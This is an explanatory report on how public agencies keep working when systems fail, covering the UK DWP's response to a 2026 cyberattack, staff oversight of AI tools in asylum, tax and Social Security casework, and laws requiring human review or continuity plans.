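The DWP switched off the services itself to keep the attackers out. David Knott, who led the government's technology team until December 2025, called this "very sensible" and inferred from the choice of public-facing services that an attack could come "through the front door", according to London Loves Business' *State pension and Universal Credit portals remain offline*. An agency can make that choice quickly only if it can serve urgent cases some other way. The DWP also did not rush to restore the services, arguing that doing so too fast could create a much bigger risk for claimants.

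Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the attack was AI-enabled, but he did not explain what AI had done (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*).

### What continued and what stalled

The DWP makes about 2.5 million regular payments each working day, worth some £1.3 billion, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*. The DWP said these payments continued throughout the outage. The work that stalled needed new information from the public, such as a new claim, a change of address or a self-employed person's monthly earnings.

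The largest benefit affected was Universal Credit, which 8.4 million people were receiving in August, some of them in work. Personal Independence Payment, Disability Living Allowance and Attendance Allowance help with the extra costs of disability. *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack*, guidance from the charity Citizens Advice, explains which claims people could still make and which they could later backdate.

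| Work | During the outage | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Regular pensions and benefits | Continued | No action needed |
| New Universal Credit claims | Stopped online until 2 December; phone for urgent cases | Claimant can ask for backdating |
| New claims for the three disability benefits | By phone | No backdating |
| Changes of circumstances | By phone or at a jobcentre if urgent | Online journal, once available |
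| Reporting a death through Tell Us Once, a service that informs several departments | Disrupted | A new reference number from the registrar if the old one had expired |

Some of the stalled work also affects payments that still go out on time, because the records behind them can become less accurate each day. If the DWP does not hear about a death or a new job, it may keep paying the old amount and have to recover the money later.

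The shutdown also affected services outside the DWP. Northern Ireland runs its benefits on DWP systems, so its online services failed, although its phone lines and offices stayed open, according to Freedom Bunker's *Britain’s Benefits System Goes Dark After Hackers Hit The Welfare Department* (2026). In Scotland, Highland Council suspended its access to several DWP systems as a precaution.

### How clearing payments in advance bought time

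Pat McFadden, the minister responsible for the DWP, said the shutdown could not have delayed the money due on Friday 27 November because payments were cleared several days ahead.

McFadden did not give the exact number of days. Suppose the DWP sends payment instructions to the banks three working days ahead. It would have sent Friday's instructions on Tuesday, those for Monday 30 November on Wednesday, and those for Tuesday 1 December on Thursday, hours before the shutdown. The stock of payments already on their way would then have been

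3 × 2.5 million = 7.5 million payments

worth about £3.9 billion. The timing helped as well. The DWP does not pay at weekends, so its technicians had two extra days in which no money was due.

Under this assumption, the first payday at risk was Wednesday 2 December, because the DWP would have had to send the payment instructions on the Friday before. But the DWP was still reporting normal payments that Wednesday. Either it clears payments more than three days ahead, or its staff could still send instructions while the public websites were off.

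There is some evidence that staff could. UA.News' *UK Department for Work and Pensions deploys 600 staff after cyberattack*, which drew on a BBC report, stated before Monday's shift that the DWP had restored its internal systems and was blocking only outside access. Volny, a Czech news site, reported that staff had regained access to only some internal applications by 1 December. Payments for the first days had probably been cleared in advance, and later ones probably went through working payment systems, but the DWP has not said when it sent each day's instructions.

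The DWP may also have had a backup system. In 2022 it invited bids for emergency infrastructure that could keep payments going after a catastrophic attack (The Stack, 2022). The contract was worth an estimated £2.5 million, and the DWP wanted the system running by 1 December that year. It is unclear whether the DWP completed the system or used any of it in 2026.

Clearing payments in advance works best when the amounts stay the same. The DWP can calculate a pensioner's next payment from the last one. Universal Credit changes with a household's earnings, so a self-employed claimant has to report them before the DWP can work out the next payment. Advance clearing protected claimants whose payments staff or software had calculated by Thursday evening, but not those whose earnings reports were due on Friday.

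### Extra phone staff and the work they left

The DWP moved staff to its helplines to take urgent calls. Reports of how many differ:

- UA.News and LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* gave 600, the number planned for Monday 30 November.
- HeadTopics' *DWP urges public to hold off calls after AI-enabled cyber attack*, a summary of a Daily Mail story, gave over 1,000.
- Volny gave 1,400, also for the Monday.

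The DWP may have raised the number as calls came in, or the reported figures may cover different groups. None of the reports gives the number of people the helplines normally employ, so it is unclear whether this was a large increase.

Even 1,400 people cannot replace a website that serves millions. If each worked seven hours and took three calls an hour, they could handle

1,400 × 7 × 3 = 29,400 calls a day

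Calls from only 1% of the 8.4 million people on Universal Credit would total 84,000, or almost three days' work. Baroness Sherlock, a government minister, therefore told the House of Lords that people should preferably not ring except in an emergency. The DWP kept the lines to their usual weekday hours, on the grounds that regular payments were unaffected, so someone who found on Friday evening that a payment was missing could not speak to the helpline until Monday.

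The 1,400 also had jobs they were not doing. Volny points out that part of the problem may appear after the computers are repaired, when officials turn to the accumulated work. If all 1,400 stayed on the phones for a working week, they would leave undone

1,400 × 5 × 7 = 49,000 hours

or about 33 staff-years of other work. The DWP has not said what that work was. If the staff came from claims processing, they would return to a backlog of their own as well as the claims that people could not submit. If they came from training or policy teams, claimants might notice very little.

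People could make new Universal Credit claims online again on 2 December, but they had to verify their identity documents by phone or in a jobcentre. Each claim therefore needed more staff time than usual, just as a wave of delayed claims was arriving.

### Reports of payments made by hand

Media Drum World's *DWP cyber-attack* says the Guardian reported before Monday's payday that staff might have to process tens of thousands of payments by hand. The concern was mainly about people who had been unable to submit information needed for their next payment. The DWP has not published a count of the payments that staff did process by hand.

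The DWP's account is consistent with the Guardian's but gives less sense of scale. *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, the department's published answers to claimants, refers to "a small number of cases" in which people had missed a deadline and their payment might be affected. Staff would contact these people and take the information themselves. The two accounts could describe the same group, because 50,000 payments is a lot of manual work but only 2% of one day's total.

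If staff needed ten minutes to phone a claimant, record the earnings and release a payment, 50,000 payments would take about 8,300 hours. A staff of 1,400 could finish them in a little under one seven-hour day if they answered no other calls. At the same pace, processing all 2.5 million of a day's payments would need nearly 60,000 people. The manual fallback could cover the exceptions only because the software still handled nearly all the other payments.

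Calling claimants requires spare staff and a list of who missed a deadline, which is in the DWP's systems. Access to internal applications probably made this fallback possible while the public website was down.

### Jobcentres and the security checks

Claimants could also go to a jobcentre, the local office for working-age benefits. Volny reported that on Friday 27 November the PCS, a civil service union, called for all jobcentres to close because staff without access to some systems could not make the necessary security checks. This account of the union's position is second-hand and does not specify whether the checks concerned claimants' identities or staff safety.

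Both kinds matter for a manual fallback. If an official can't confirm who a visitor is, changing that person's bank details could help a thief. If a visitor has threatened staff before and the warning is in a system that is down, the official won't see it before they meet.

The DWP said on 2 December that jobcentres were still open, so it had not met the union's demand by then. The problem was probably worst on the first day, before staff got some of their applications back, but the reports do not include the number of people who left a jobcentre that Friday without help.

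### Backdating and sanctions

The DWP could not process everyone's claims in time, so it promised to backdate the claims of people who could not claim online, "where appropriate", once services returned. Citizens Advice told people to try each day and record when they had tried, because they could ask to be paid from the date of their first attempt.

This makes claimants responsible for proving when they first tried to claim. A paper form, as in Rhode Island, gives the office something it can date, but a failed visit to a website may leave no record that an official can find later. *DWP cyber attack* (Kelly, 2026) reports that on the first day the DWP only advised people to try again later, so some of them may have no note of when they first tried. The DWP could avoid most disputes by accepting 27 November as the starting date for anyone who plausibly tried to claim that week, though a few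 people would then receive money for days before they needed help.

Backdating also does not shorten the wait. A person who loses a job and cannot claim for five days eventually receives the full amount, but the rent may be due before the money arrives.

People claiming disability benefits were worse off, because they cannot backdate Personal Independence Payment, Disability Living Allowance or Attendance Allowance. They could claim by phone, but the DWP was asking the public to keep the lines free. Although the request to wait was reasonable for most people, someone starting one of these claims could permanently lose a week's benefit for each week of delay. Citizens Advice told people who could not get through to record the time they called and how long they waited.

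The DWP also relaxed its sanctions, which are benefit cuts for people who miss an appointment or fail to do something the rules require. It promised not to sanction anyone who missed an appointment or could not report a change because of the attack, accepting that it might be at fault when it did not hear from a claimant. Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, had used software that treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

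The promise was narrow, since the DWP did not suspend sanctions in general and those it had processed before the attack still applied. IBTimes UK's *DWP Promises Funds Will Be 'Paid as Normal' After Cyber Attack* reported the case of Jacob Dwight, a 21-year-old from Stockport, who feared losing a quarter of his income because he could not get into his account to explain a missed meeting. If the meeting was before the attack, the outage did not cause him to miss it but did stop him from explaining why he had. An official who can read his file could settle this easily, but a rule based only on dates might get it wrong.

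### What is still unknown about the British case

Almost all the evidence that payments were unaffected comes from the DWP, and several claimants reported missing money. IBTimes UK reported that Benyamin Abdollahi, a 19-year-old carer from Birmingham, did not receive his Carer's Allowance and borrowed from friends. UA.News reported that Samantha Rea, from Cardiff, was missing £1,600. The DWP saw no sign that such delays were connected to the attack, and McFadden said that a small number of payments always fail.

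Individual cases can't show whether more payments failed than usual. If one payment in 1,000 normally fails, 2,500 people go without their money on an ordinary day, and reporters could easily find some of them in a week like this. Comparing failed payments on 27 and 30 November with those on earlier Fridays and Mondays would give much better evidence, but the DWP hasn't published such a comparison.

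The DWP found no evidence of lost customer data, but on 2 December it was still investigating whether anyone had accessed or removed information. It has not explained how the attackers got in or who they were. Burnham ordered an investigation of the attack, an expert-led review of the DWP and a rapid assessment of other departments' defences, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). McFadden would not promise to publish all the findings, because technical details could help other attackers.

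The DWP said that it had put "well-rehearsed plans" into action at once, but its claim to have rehearsed is similarly hard to test. Volny reported that the DWP's leaders had discussed a possible attack earlier in November and that its annual report had rated cyber security a high risk, which at least suggests that the event did not surprise them. Moving hundreds of people to the phones by Monday also suggests some preparation. But details of how many staff the plan called for and how long it assumed the websites would be down are not public.

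On 3 December the minister Lilian Greenwood told MPs in a written answer that the DWP had not estimated the cost (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). The size of the backlog was also unknown then, and most of the other online services had not yet returned. Any later estimate of the cost should include the work that staff left undone when they moved to the phones.

### Two outages with different work

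| | Rhode Island, from December 2024 | United Kingdom, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | The system that caseworkers use to handle claims | Public websites, and some internal applications for a few days |
| Route for new claims | Paper forms | Phone, or wait and ask for backdating |
| Time until services began to return | About a month | Six days for Universal Credit |
| People doing the manual work | Mostly the state's own caseworkers | Helpline staff plus 600 to 1,400 from other work |
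| Work left for later | Entering and deciding paper claims | Delayed claims, and whatever the moved staff had left |

Rhode Island had the harder task, because its caseworkers lost the system they needed to decide claims. The DWP mainly lost the public's means of contacting it, and its officials got some of their tools back within days, so Britain's shorter outage is weak evidence that it had the better manual fallback. If the DWP had lost its payment systems for a month, advance clearing and 1,400 people on the phones would not have replaced them.

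The DWP could put hundreds of people on the phones within four days because it still employed them, even if it had to take them from other work. Rhode Island could not do the same in 2016, when its software failed soon after the state had dismissed people who knew how to handle the claims.

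## Generative AI in casework: can staff still check the output?

Generative AI, software that writes new text or speech on request, can weaken a manual fallback even where nobody loses a job. Officials still sign the decisions, but they increasingly work from the software's version of a case, so their ability to check it depends on whether they can go back to the original file.

Checking the output takes time, which the tools are meant to save. In British pilots, a summarising tool saved officials 23 minutes per asylum case, but reading the whole interview transcript to check the summary would use up all of that time. Meanwhile, two US agencies lost many of the staff who oversee their AI or could take over its work.

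### Four tasks and how to check them

| Task | What the software produces | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a file | A short document in place of dozens of pages | The full file, and time to look for what is missing |
| Searching policy | An answer drawn from official guidance | The guidance itself, and enough knowledge to notice that another rule applies |
| Drafting a decision | Findings, reasons and an outcome | The file, the rules and the power to decide the opposite |
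| Answering calls | A spoken reply that no official hears | A recording or transcript, usually after the caller has hung up |

Suppose an asylum applicant tells her interviewer that soldiers came to her house in March. Ten pages later in the transcript, she corrects the month to May, which matches her written statement. A summary that records only March makes her appear to contradict that statement, and the official may doubt the rest of her account.

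To catch this, the official has to open the transcript, know that a correction during an interview differs from a contradiction, and have time to find the right page. The official must also be free to depart from the summary without a manager treating the extra half hour as poor performance. Michigan's examiners could also open their files, but the agency's rules on averaged wages still led them to the wrong answer.

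Omissions in an AI summary are harder to catch than mistakes. A caseworker may notice that a wrong month doesn't match the written statement, but if the summary leaves out a brief mention of an arrest, only someone who reads the transcript can discover it.

### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office, the UK interior ministry that decides asylum claims, tried two AI tools in 2024. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a large language model to condense interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises the ministry's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares officials who used each tool with colleagues who did not.

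| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot period, 2024 | May to June, September to October | October to December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |
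| Doubted its accuracy | 23% not fully confident | 5% not confident |

Technical specialists read every summary before officials saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The 23% of respondents who were not fully confident were therefore judging summaries that had already passed a check. They were probably six people, since 23% of 26 responses is about six.

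The summaries did not cite the pages they drew on. The designers left out citations to keep the pilot technically simple, and some officials said they saved little time as a result. Only 42% thought the summaries gave them the right amount of information, although 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly.

Policy search was easier to check. It gave references, and the Home Office designed it so that officials still had to open the full country note. Users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries. About 12 of the 37 minutes saved came before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

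By November 2025 all asylum decision-makers had access to policy search, and the Home Office planned to roll out the summaries fully in the new year, according to a minister's written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2025). In March 2026 the same minister was still citing the time savings from the pilots (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026).

Critics object to relying on such summaries at all. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by a British digital rights group, warns that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English adds a risk of misinterpretation. Lawyers quoted by the Electronic Immigration Network, an immigration law information service, say that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of indexing the existing evidence, and that applicants might be able to challenge decisions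 on that ground.

### How much of the saving survives a full check

The Home Office reports that 23 minutes was 32% of the time officials spent reviewing a transcript. Without the tool, the review therefore took about

23 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 72 minutes

and with it about 49. Officials in the pilot evidently still spent time on the transcript, so they may already have checked some of what they read. The table estimates what further checking would cost, assuming that a summary contains 20 factual statements and takes five minutes to read.

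| Further check on each case | Extra minutes | Minutes still saved |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond what officials did in the pilot | 0 | 23 |
| Trace 20 statements using page references, 20 seconds each | 7 | 16 |
| Trace 20 statements without references, one minute each | 20 | 3 |
| Review the whole transcript as before, then compare the summary | 28 | −5 |

If officials read everything, the tool adds five minutes per case. Page references would preserve about two thirds of the time saved, which makes them the least time-consuming improvement available. However, checking statements against the cited pages finds only errors in what the summary includes. The official in the earlier example would find the wrong month but not the missing arrest.

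The 23-minute saving also excludes the time specialists spent checking the summaries. If they needed more than 23 minutes for each one, the Home Office spent more time on the pilot than it saved. That may be acceptable in a trial, but in a national rollout specialists could not review every summary without cancelling much of the benefit, and if they stopped reviewing them, the faulty 9% would reach officials.

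A sample is a possible compromise. For 1,000 cases, the tool would save about 383 hours and produce about 90 faulty summaries. Checking 200 cases in full would cost

200 × 28 ÷ 60 ≈ 93 hours

which leaves 290 hours of savings. The sample would contain about 18 of the faulty summaries, and officials would have to catch the other 72 in their ordinary reading. Many of those faults may be harmless, and the Home Office has not published how many would have changed a decision. A sample would show whether the error rate was rising, but it would do little for the applicants outside it.

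### What the pilots were too small to detect

The Home Office found no effect on decision quality. Its quality assessors reviewed a sample of decisions from each group and upheld a similar proportion. The sample size isn't public, but even a review of all 429 logged cases in the summarising pilot would have been a weak test. If the tool had raised the share of bad decisions from 10% to 15%, a comparison of 334 cases with 95 would have missed the increase roughly three times in four.

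The trial also could not reveal a loss of skill. Its 334 cases were spread over 105 places in the two test groups, or about three logged cases per official in each eight-week phase, which is too few for anyone to forget how to read a transcript. The experiments on pilots and doctors suggest that the risk comes with long use, when officials rarely do the task unaided.

The Home Office interviewed users to look for over-reliance. None of those who tried the summaries thought these had influenced their decisions, but people may not notice their own automation bias. A stronger test would have been to give officials some summaries with deliberate mistakes and count how many they caught. The specialists' filter instead removed the summaries that would have tested officials' attention.

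The time-savings figures came from officials' own logs, and the Home Office chose units for their availability, not because they were representative. It acknowledges both limits, and that the numbers were too small to test fully whether effects differed between groups of applicants. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for published findings, independent review and comprehensive guidance for caseworkers.

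Who conducted the interview also matters. The Home Office describes the summaries as a way to become familiar, or familiar again, with a case. An official who interviewed the applicant may remember the correction from March to May, but one who takes over the file has only the summary until they open the transcript.

### When the software drafts the decision

A draft decision is harder to check than a summary because the conclusion is already there. Consider an official who decides appeals against refused benefits. Writing a decision takes two hours, while reading a good draft against the file takes 15 minutes. If the official disagrees with the draft, the case takes

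15 + 120 = 135 minutes

or nine times as long as agreeing. An official with eight appeals to finish that day can afford to disagree only once or twice, however free they are on paper. The review that consultants proposed to Michigan's unemployment agency had the same imbalance.

Officials could write down the outcome and the main reason for it before opening the draft. This takes a few minutes, means that someone has judged the case independently, and keeps officials in practice. Managers could also count how often officials reject drafts, as an early warning. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the drafts are excellent or that nobody reads them, and managers could find out which by planting errors in a few drafts.

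### The IRS loses people who build and oversee its AI

An agency also needs people who can tell whether a tool works at all. The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022. Three fifths of the 126 were still in development. The tools for finding fraud and errors in tax returns usually give a risk score or recommend an audit, and an official decides whether to pursue the case.

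While the list grew, the staff behind it shrank. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March 2026 audit, describes the losses between January and May 2025:

- The research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time, about a tenth of its staff. Most of the 63 had designed, developed or overseen AI projects.
- The team that governs the agency's AI lost more than three quarters of its people, including contractors.
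- A technology team that supported 11 projects lost half its staff and paused or suspended support for ten of them.

The procurement office lost over 40% of its staff in May and June. About 80% of the AI projects involved contractors, so the remaining officials sometimes struggled to answer questions about what the agency had bought. The IRS later rehired some of the dismissed AI specialists but moved many of them to other work.

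The agency has not identified which skills it needs to support its AI, and has no plan to fill the gaps. A hiring freeze stops it from using its special authority to recruit data scientists quickly, so it relies on training existing staff. Its human resources official said the IRS and the Treasury had to finish their strategic plans first, but in August 2025 the Treasury told all its technology organisations to start using approved AI tools immediately.

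One official told GAO that the IRS might never deploy a model that ranks tax returns for audit, because the programme might no longer have auditors to act on the results. Shelving the model would waste the money spent on it, but letting it produce rankings that nobody tested would be worse.

Audits are the main check on such a model. Auditors examine the returns that the software predicts contain errors, and the results show whether the predictions were right. Officials warned that fewer audits would leave too little data to train new models or retrain old ones when tax law changes. If a new form of evasion appeared in one audit in 1,000, the IRS would see it ten times in 10,000 audits but only twice in 2,000, too few cases to learn a pattern from. Auditors also need to examine some returns that the model ranked as safe, to find errors it missed.

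The IRS has begun to repair some of its oversight. A policy adopted in February 2026 brought back group reviews of high-impact uses, with tax professionals, data scientists and lawyers among the reviewers, and the agency agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations. These reviews depend on a reliable list of the tools in use. GAO found that the IRS's list omitted several contractor-provided AI tools for building criminal cases. More than a quarter of the entries lacked information on how the tool would benefit the agency.

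### The Social Security phone bot

The Social Security Administration has gone further than the Home Office or the IRS in putting software in direct contact with the public. Callers to its national number can speak to a bot that answers 74 frequently asked questions. Those with more complicated questions can try to get past the bot by saying "agent", according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

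The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit requested by Senator Elizabeth Warren, gives the fullest account of the change. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024, which ended in September of that year, and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025. The agency served 68 million callers in fiscal 2025, which was 65% more than the year before. Staff answered 9.3 million callers who waited in the queue and 23.8 million who accepted a callback:

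9.3 + 23.8 = 33.1 million

By the same calculation, staff served about 37.6 million callers in fiscal 2024, though the auditors did not verify that year's figures. Automation therefore accounted for all of the growth, and staff handled several million fewer calls.

The bot's share of calls is uncertain. In fiscal 2025, automation handled about half of the calls that got an answer, but only 37% counting the 25 million calls that ended without service. Until April 2025, the agency counted the automated system's responses instead of calls, so one caller could count several times. In September 2025, automation handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls, or 31%, according to AARP. The latest figure, for fiscal 2026, is 40%, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the agency's release. That figure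 includes automated call routing as well as voice recognition.

A bot that gives approved answers to a fixed list of 74 questions is easier to check than a tool that writes a new summary each time. An expert could read all the answers in a day. It is harder to check whether the bot understood the caller. For example, a widow who asks when her payment will arrive may get a correct answer about payment dates when she needs to know that she has not yet claimed a survivor's benefit.

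The agency says that it routinely reviews transcripts of calls, including automated ones. This would not take much staff time. Reading 400 randomly chosen bot calls a month at ten minutes each would take 67 hours, and if 5% of answers were wrong, the sample would put the error rate between about 3% and 7%. The inspector general did not test how often the bot's answers were right. The agency's figure of 87% for problems solved on first contact comes from a survey offered only after a conversation with an employee, so it leaves out callers who speak only to the bot.

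### Fewer experts behind the bot

The number of phone agents fell from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 between October 2024 and June 2025. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees to the phones each day. The average time to answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5, and was 5.6 minutes for fiscal 2026. This measure counts people who accept the first offer of a callback as not having waited. In September 2025, when the average by this measure was about seven minutes, people who stayed in the queue waited 19 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited just over an hour.

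The agency moved more staff to support the phone line, nearly 2,600 in fiscal 2026, according to Foster's *Social Security had about 25 million abandoned calls*, an account of a November 2026 inspector general report. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities says the agency took 800 people off processing claims and other requests in January 2026, and that many of the reassigned staff received only a few hours' phone training. A new claims specialist usually needs two years to learn the job.

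The Social Security Administration's full-time permanent staff fell by 15%, from 56,645 to 48,430. By 30 September 2026 the number was 48,530, and the agency had hired 1,687 people that year, compared with fewer than 100 in 2025. At the start of 2026, fewer than 850 of its roughly 50,000 employees were in their first two years of federal service, which meant few people were learning the work of the experienced staff who would eventually leave.

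If the bot stopped working, staff would face its 1.6 million monthly calls on top of the 2.8 million they answered in an average month of fiscal 2025. If those calls were as long as the ones staff take now, the agency would need about 2,900 people on the phones in addition to the current 5,000. The actual number would be lower, because the bot takes simpler questions and callers could use the website. The phone system has also become more reliable, with two outages on the new platform by June 2026, compared with 13 disruptions on the old one between November 2023 and May 2024. A long failure of the bot therefore looks less likely than wrong answers slowly accumulating.

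KFF Health News reported that lawmakers and former employees feared the agency was replacing experienced people with rushed AI. This is hard to prove because staff left during a government-wide drive to cut jobs, which would probably have happened without the bot. The bot did make up for some of the lost staff, since callers with simple questions no longer needed an agent.

### Does the saved time go to harder work?

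Agencies argue that AI takes over routine work and frees staff for cases that need judgement. The argument is sound in principle. An asylum official who saves 37 minutes on searching country notes could spend them on a difficult credibility question, and a phone agent who no longer explains how to replace a Medicare card could help someone whose benefit has stopped.

Social Security moved claims staff to the phones even as the number of calls handled by its phone bot rose almost tenfold, the reverse of what this argument implies. It did so partly because calls surged after Congress changed benefits for 3.2 million people, and without the bot it would have had to move even more staff. The agency's auditors did not examine whether the transfers slowed work in the field offices, and the agency says it has found no major problems there.

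The backlog of first-time disability claims is a limited measure. It rose from 853,000 in June 2026 to 911,000 at the end of September, according to International Business Times UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000*, although decisions took an average of 24 fewer days than a year earlier. State offices decide these claims and lost 8.5% of their employees in fiscal 2026, so time saved on the national phone line could not easily have helped them.

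The Home Office has not published what officials did with the time they saved. It said it needed a larger sample to judge value for money. Policy search may also have changed how officials learn. Users said they had less need to ask for extra input, which helps new recruits who would otherwise wait for a busy colleague. But when recruits ask colleagues, they also learn why a rule exists, and experienced officials notice what they have misunderstood.

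AI may also catch mistakes that people make, which is the better argument for keeping it in casework. Imagine 1,000 transcripts that each contain one crucial detail. Officials miss it in 10% of cases and the software in 9%. If the official reads the transcript first and then compares it with the summary, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the detail in only

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.09 = 9 cases

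An official who reads only the summary misses it in at least 90. The mistakes would be partly related, because a badly interpreted passage can mislead both, but the gain should still be large. This approach loses five minutes, as shown in the earlier table. An agency could use it for refusals, where a mistake may send someone back to danger, and rely on summaries with page references elsewhere.

### A test of staff without the tool

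None of the three agencies appears to have published a test of how well its staff work after a tool is taken away. The Home Office compared officials with and without its tools at the same time, which measures the tools' benefit but not the effect of prolonged use on staff. Before running such a test, the IRS would have to identify the skills it needs. Social Security asked the public in August 2026 for ideas on its AI strategy, including ways to help staff adopt AI tools, according to FedScoop's *SSA seeks direction for new enterprise AI strategy*. The topics FedScoop described did not include practice without the tools.

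The Home Office could run such a test cheaply, because it already has a baseline of 72 minutes per transcript and a system for assessing decisions. Once the summaries have been in daily use for a year, it could have 40 officials each handle five live cases without them and compare their speed and quality with the 2024 comparison group. The officials would still be deciding real claims, so the cost would be only the lost saving:

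200 × 23 ÷ 60 ≈ 77 hours

If the unaided reviews took much longer than 72 minutes, or assessors upheld fewer of the decisions, the Home Office would have a first measure of how much skill its officials had lost. Harder cases or newer staff could produce the same result, so it would need to record case difficulty and staff experience. Giving the same officials a few summaries with planted errors would also test how well they can check the output. Planting errors is quicker than waiting for natural ones, because at a 9% error rate it would take more than 200 summaries to find 20 faulty ones.

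## Laws that require a human alternative or a backup

The Home Office could test its asylum officials without their AI tools at little cost, but the main laws on automated decisions do not require it to. Most of these laws protect the person whose case the software handles, by providing a human reviewer or a way to appeal. Few address whether the agency still has staff who can do the review.

Three questions show what each rule does for a manual fallback:

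- Must a person decide the case or review the decision?
- Must that person be able to check the software's output?
- Must the agency be able to work without the system?

| Rule | A person decides or reviews | That person can check | The agency can work without the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Yes, if the impact is high | Training, increasing with impact | A continuity plan, if the impact is high |
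| EU, data protection regulation | Yes, with exceptions | Not stated | No |
| EU, AI Act | Oversight of high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 | No |
| EU, NIS2 directive on cyber security | No | No | Backups and recovery plans |
| US, 2025 White House memo | Review "when appropriate" | Periodic training | A plan to stop using AI that performs badly |
| US, unemployment and food aid rules | Yes, a civil servant | Hiring on merit | No |
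| New York, LOADinG Act | No, since February 2026 | No | No, but staff keep existing duties |
| UK, data protection law since 2025 | On request | Involvement must be "meaningful" | No |

No rule in the table sets a number of cases that an agency must be able to handle by hand.

### Canada: a plan for when the system is down

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal software that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an official to make one. It still applies if an officer takes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Before a system goes live, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which scores the possible harm to people's rights, health and finances. The score places the system at one of four levels,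 and the directive's 2023 version attaches these duties to them:

| Level | Effect of a decision | Who decides | Training for staff | Plan for an outage | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief | Software may decide alone | None | None | None |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible | Software may decide alone | Documentation | None | None |
| III | High, can be hard to reverse | A person | Documentation and courses | Recovery strategy and continuity plan | Head of the department |
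| IV | Very high, irreversible | A person | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Recovery strategy and continuity plan | Treasury Board |

The levels describe how a decision affects the person concerned. An agency can usually repay a wrongly refused benefit, so a benefits system could score level II. Software could then decide every claim without human involvement, and the directive would require no plan for an outage, however many people depended on the payments.

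At levels III and IV, the plan has to cover the system being "unavailable", but Canada's Phoenix pay system kept running while it paid people the wrong amounts. The directive requires departments to monitor results on a schedule, which might catch such errors. It does not set staff numbers for the continuity plan or require a rehearsal. Phoenix's untested contingency plan could probably have met the continuity plan requirement, although the directive came later and covers only systems developed or bought after its start date.

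The wording of the contingency duty has moved closer to that of IT security. During an earlier review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Key issues, policy recommendations, and amendments* proposed aligning the duty with the terms used in the government's security policy. The duty now refers to recovery strategies and business continuity plans. In November 2024, the secretariat proposed further changes to the directive's wording. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* still used the four levels in 2026.

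Departments largely verify their own compliance by scoring their own systems and publishing the results. Systems at levels II to IV also need a review by outside experts, but the department chooses the reviewers (Government of Canada, 2025). The secretariat's listed duties are to give guidance, maintain the assessment and work with other governments. They do not include inspections. The Treasury Board may impose any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows, but there appears to be no public record of it punishing a department under the directive.

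### The United States: an opt-out that lasted four months

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022, has no legal force. One of its five principles is that people should be able to choose a person over an automated system, where appropriate, and reach someone who can fix a problem quickly.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, made part of this binding on federal agencies. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, required agencies to offer a "prominent, readily available, and accessible" way to choose a person instead of AI where practicable. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

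The opt-out had broad exceptions. It did not apply to AI used solely to detect or investigate fraud, so it would have been little help against accusations like those in Michigan. The official in charge of an agency's AI could also waive it if a human alternative would be less fair or would impose "undue hardship on the agency". An agency that had already dismissed its caseworkers could most easily show such hardship.

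The memo also required a "fallback and escalation system" through which people could contest the AI's decisions. An agency could meet this requirement with an ordinary appeals office, without having to show that it could process claims if the AI stopped working.

OMB replaced the memo on 3 April 2025, four months after the deadline, with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). The new memo gave agencies a year to apply a shorter list of practices to "high-impact" AI.

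| Safeguard | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a person instead of AI | Required where practicable | Only in pilot programmes, when possible |
| Human review of a harmful decision | Required where practicable | Required "when appropriate" |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required, with some exceptions | Not among the minimum practices |
| Training | Had to address automation bias | Interpreting the output and managing risks |

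Dropping the duty to notify people weakens the right to review, because someone who doesn't know that software was involved has less reason to ask for a person.

M-25-21 requires an agency to stop using high-impact AI that fails to comply and to have a plan for suspending AI that performs poorly. To carry out that plan without halting the service, the agency needs staff or another system to take over the work, but the memo does not require it to keep either. The earlier memo, M-24-10, did direct agencies to work out how to retire AI without significantly disrupting essential services.

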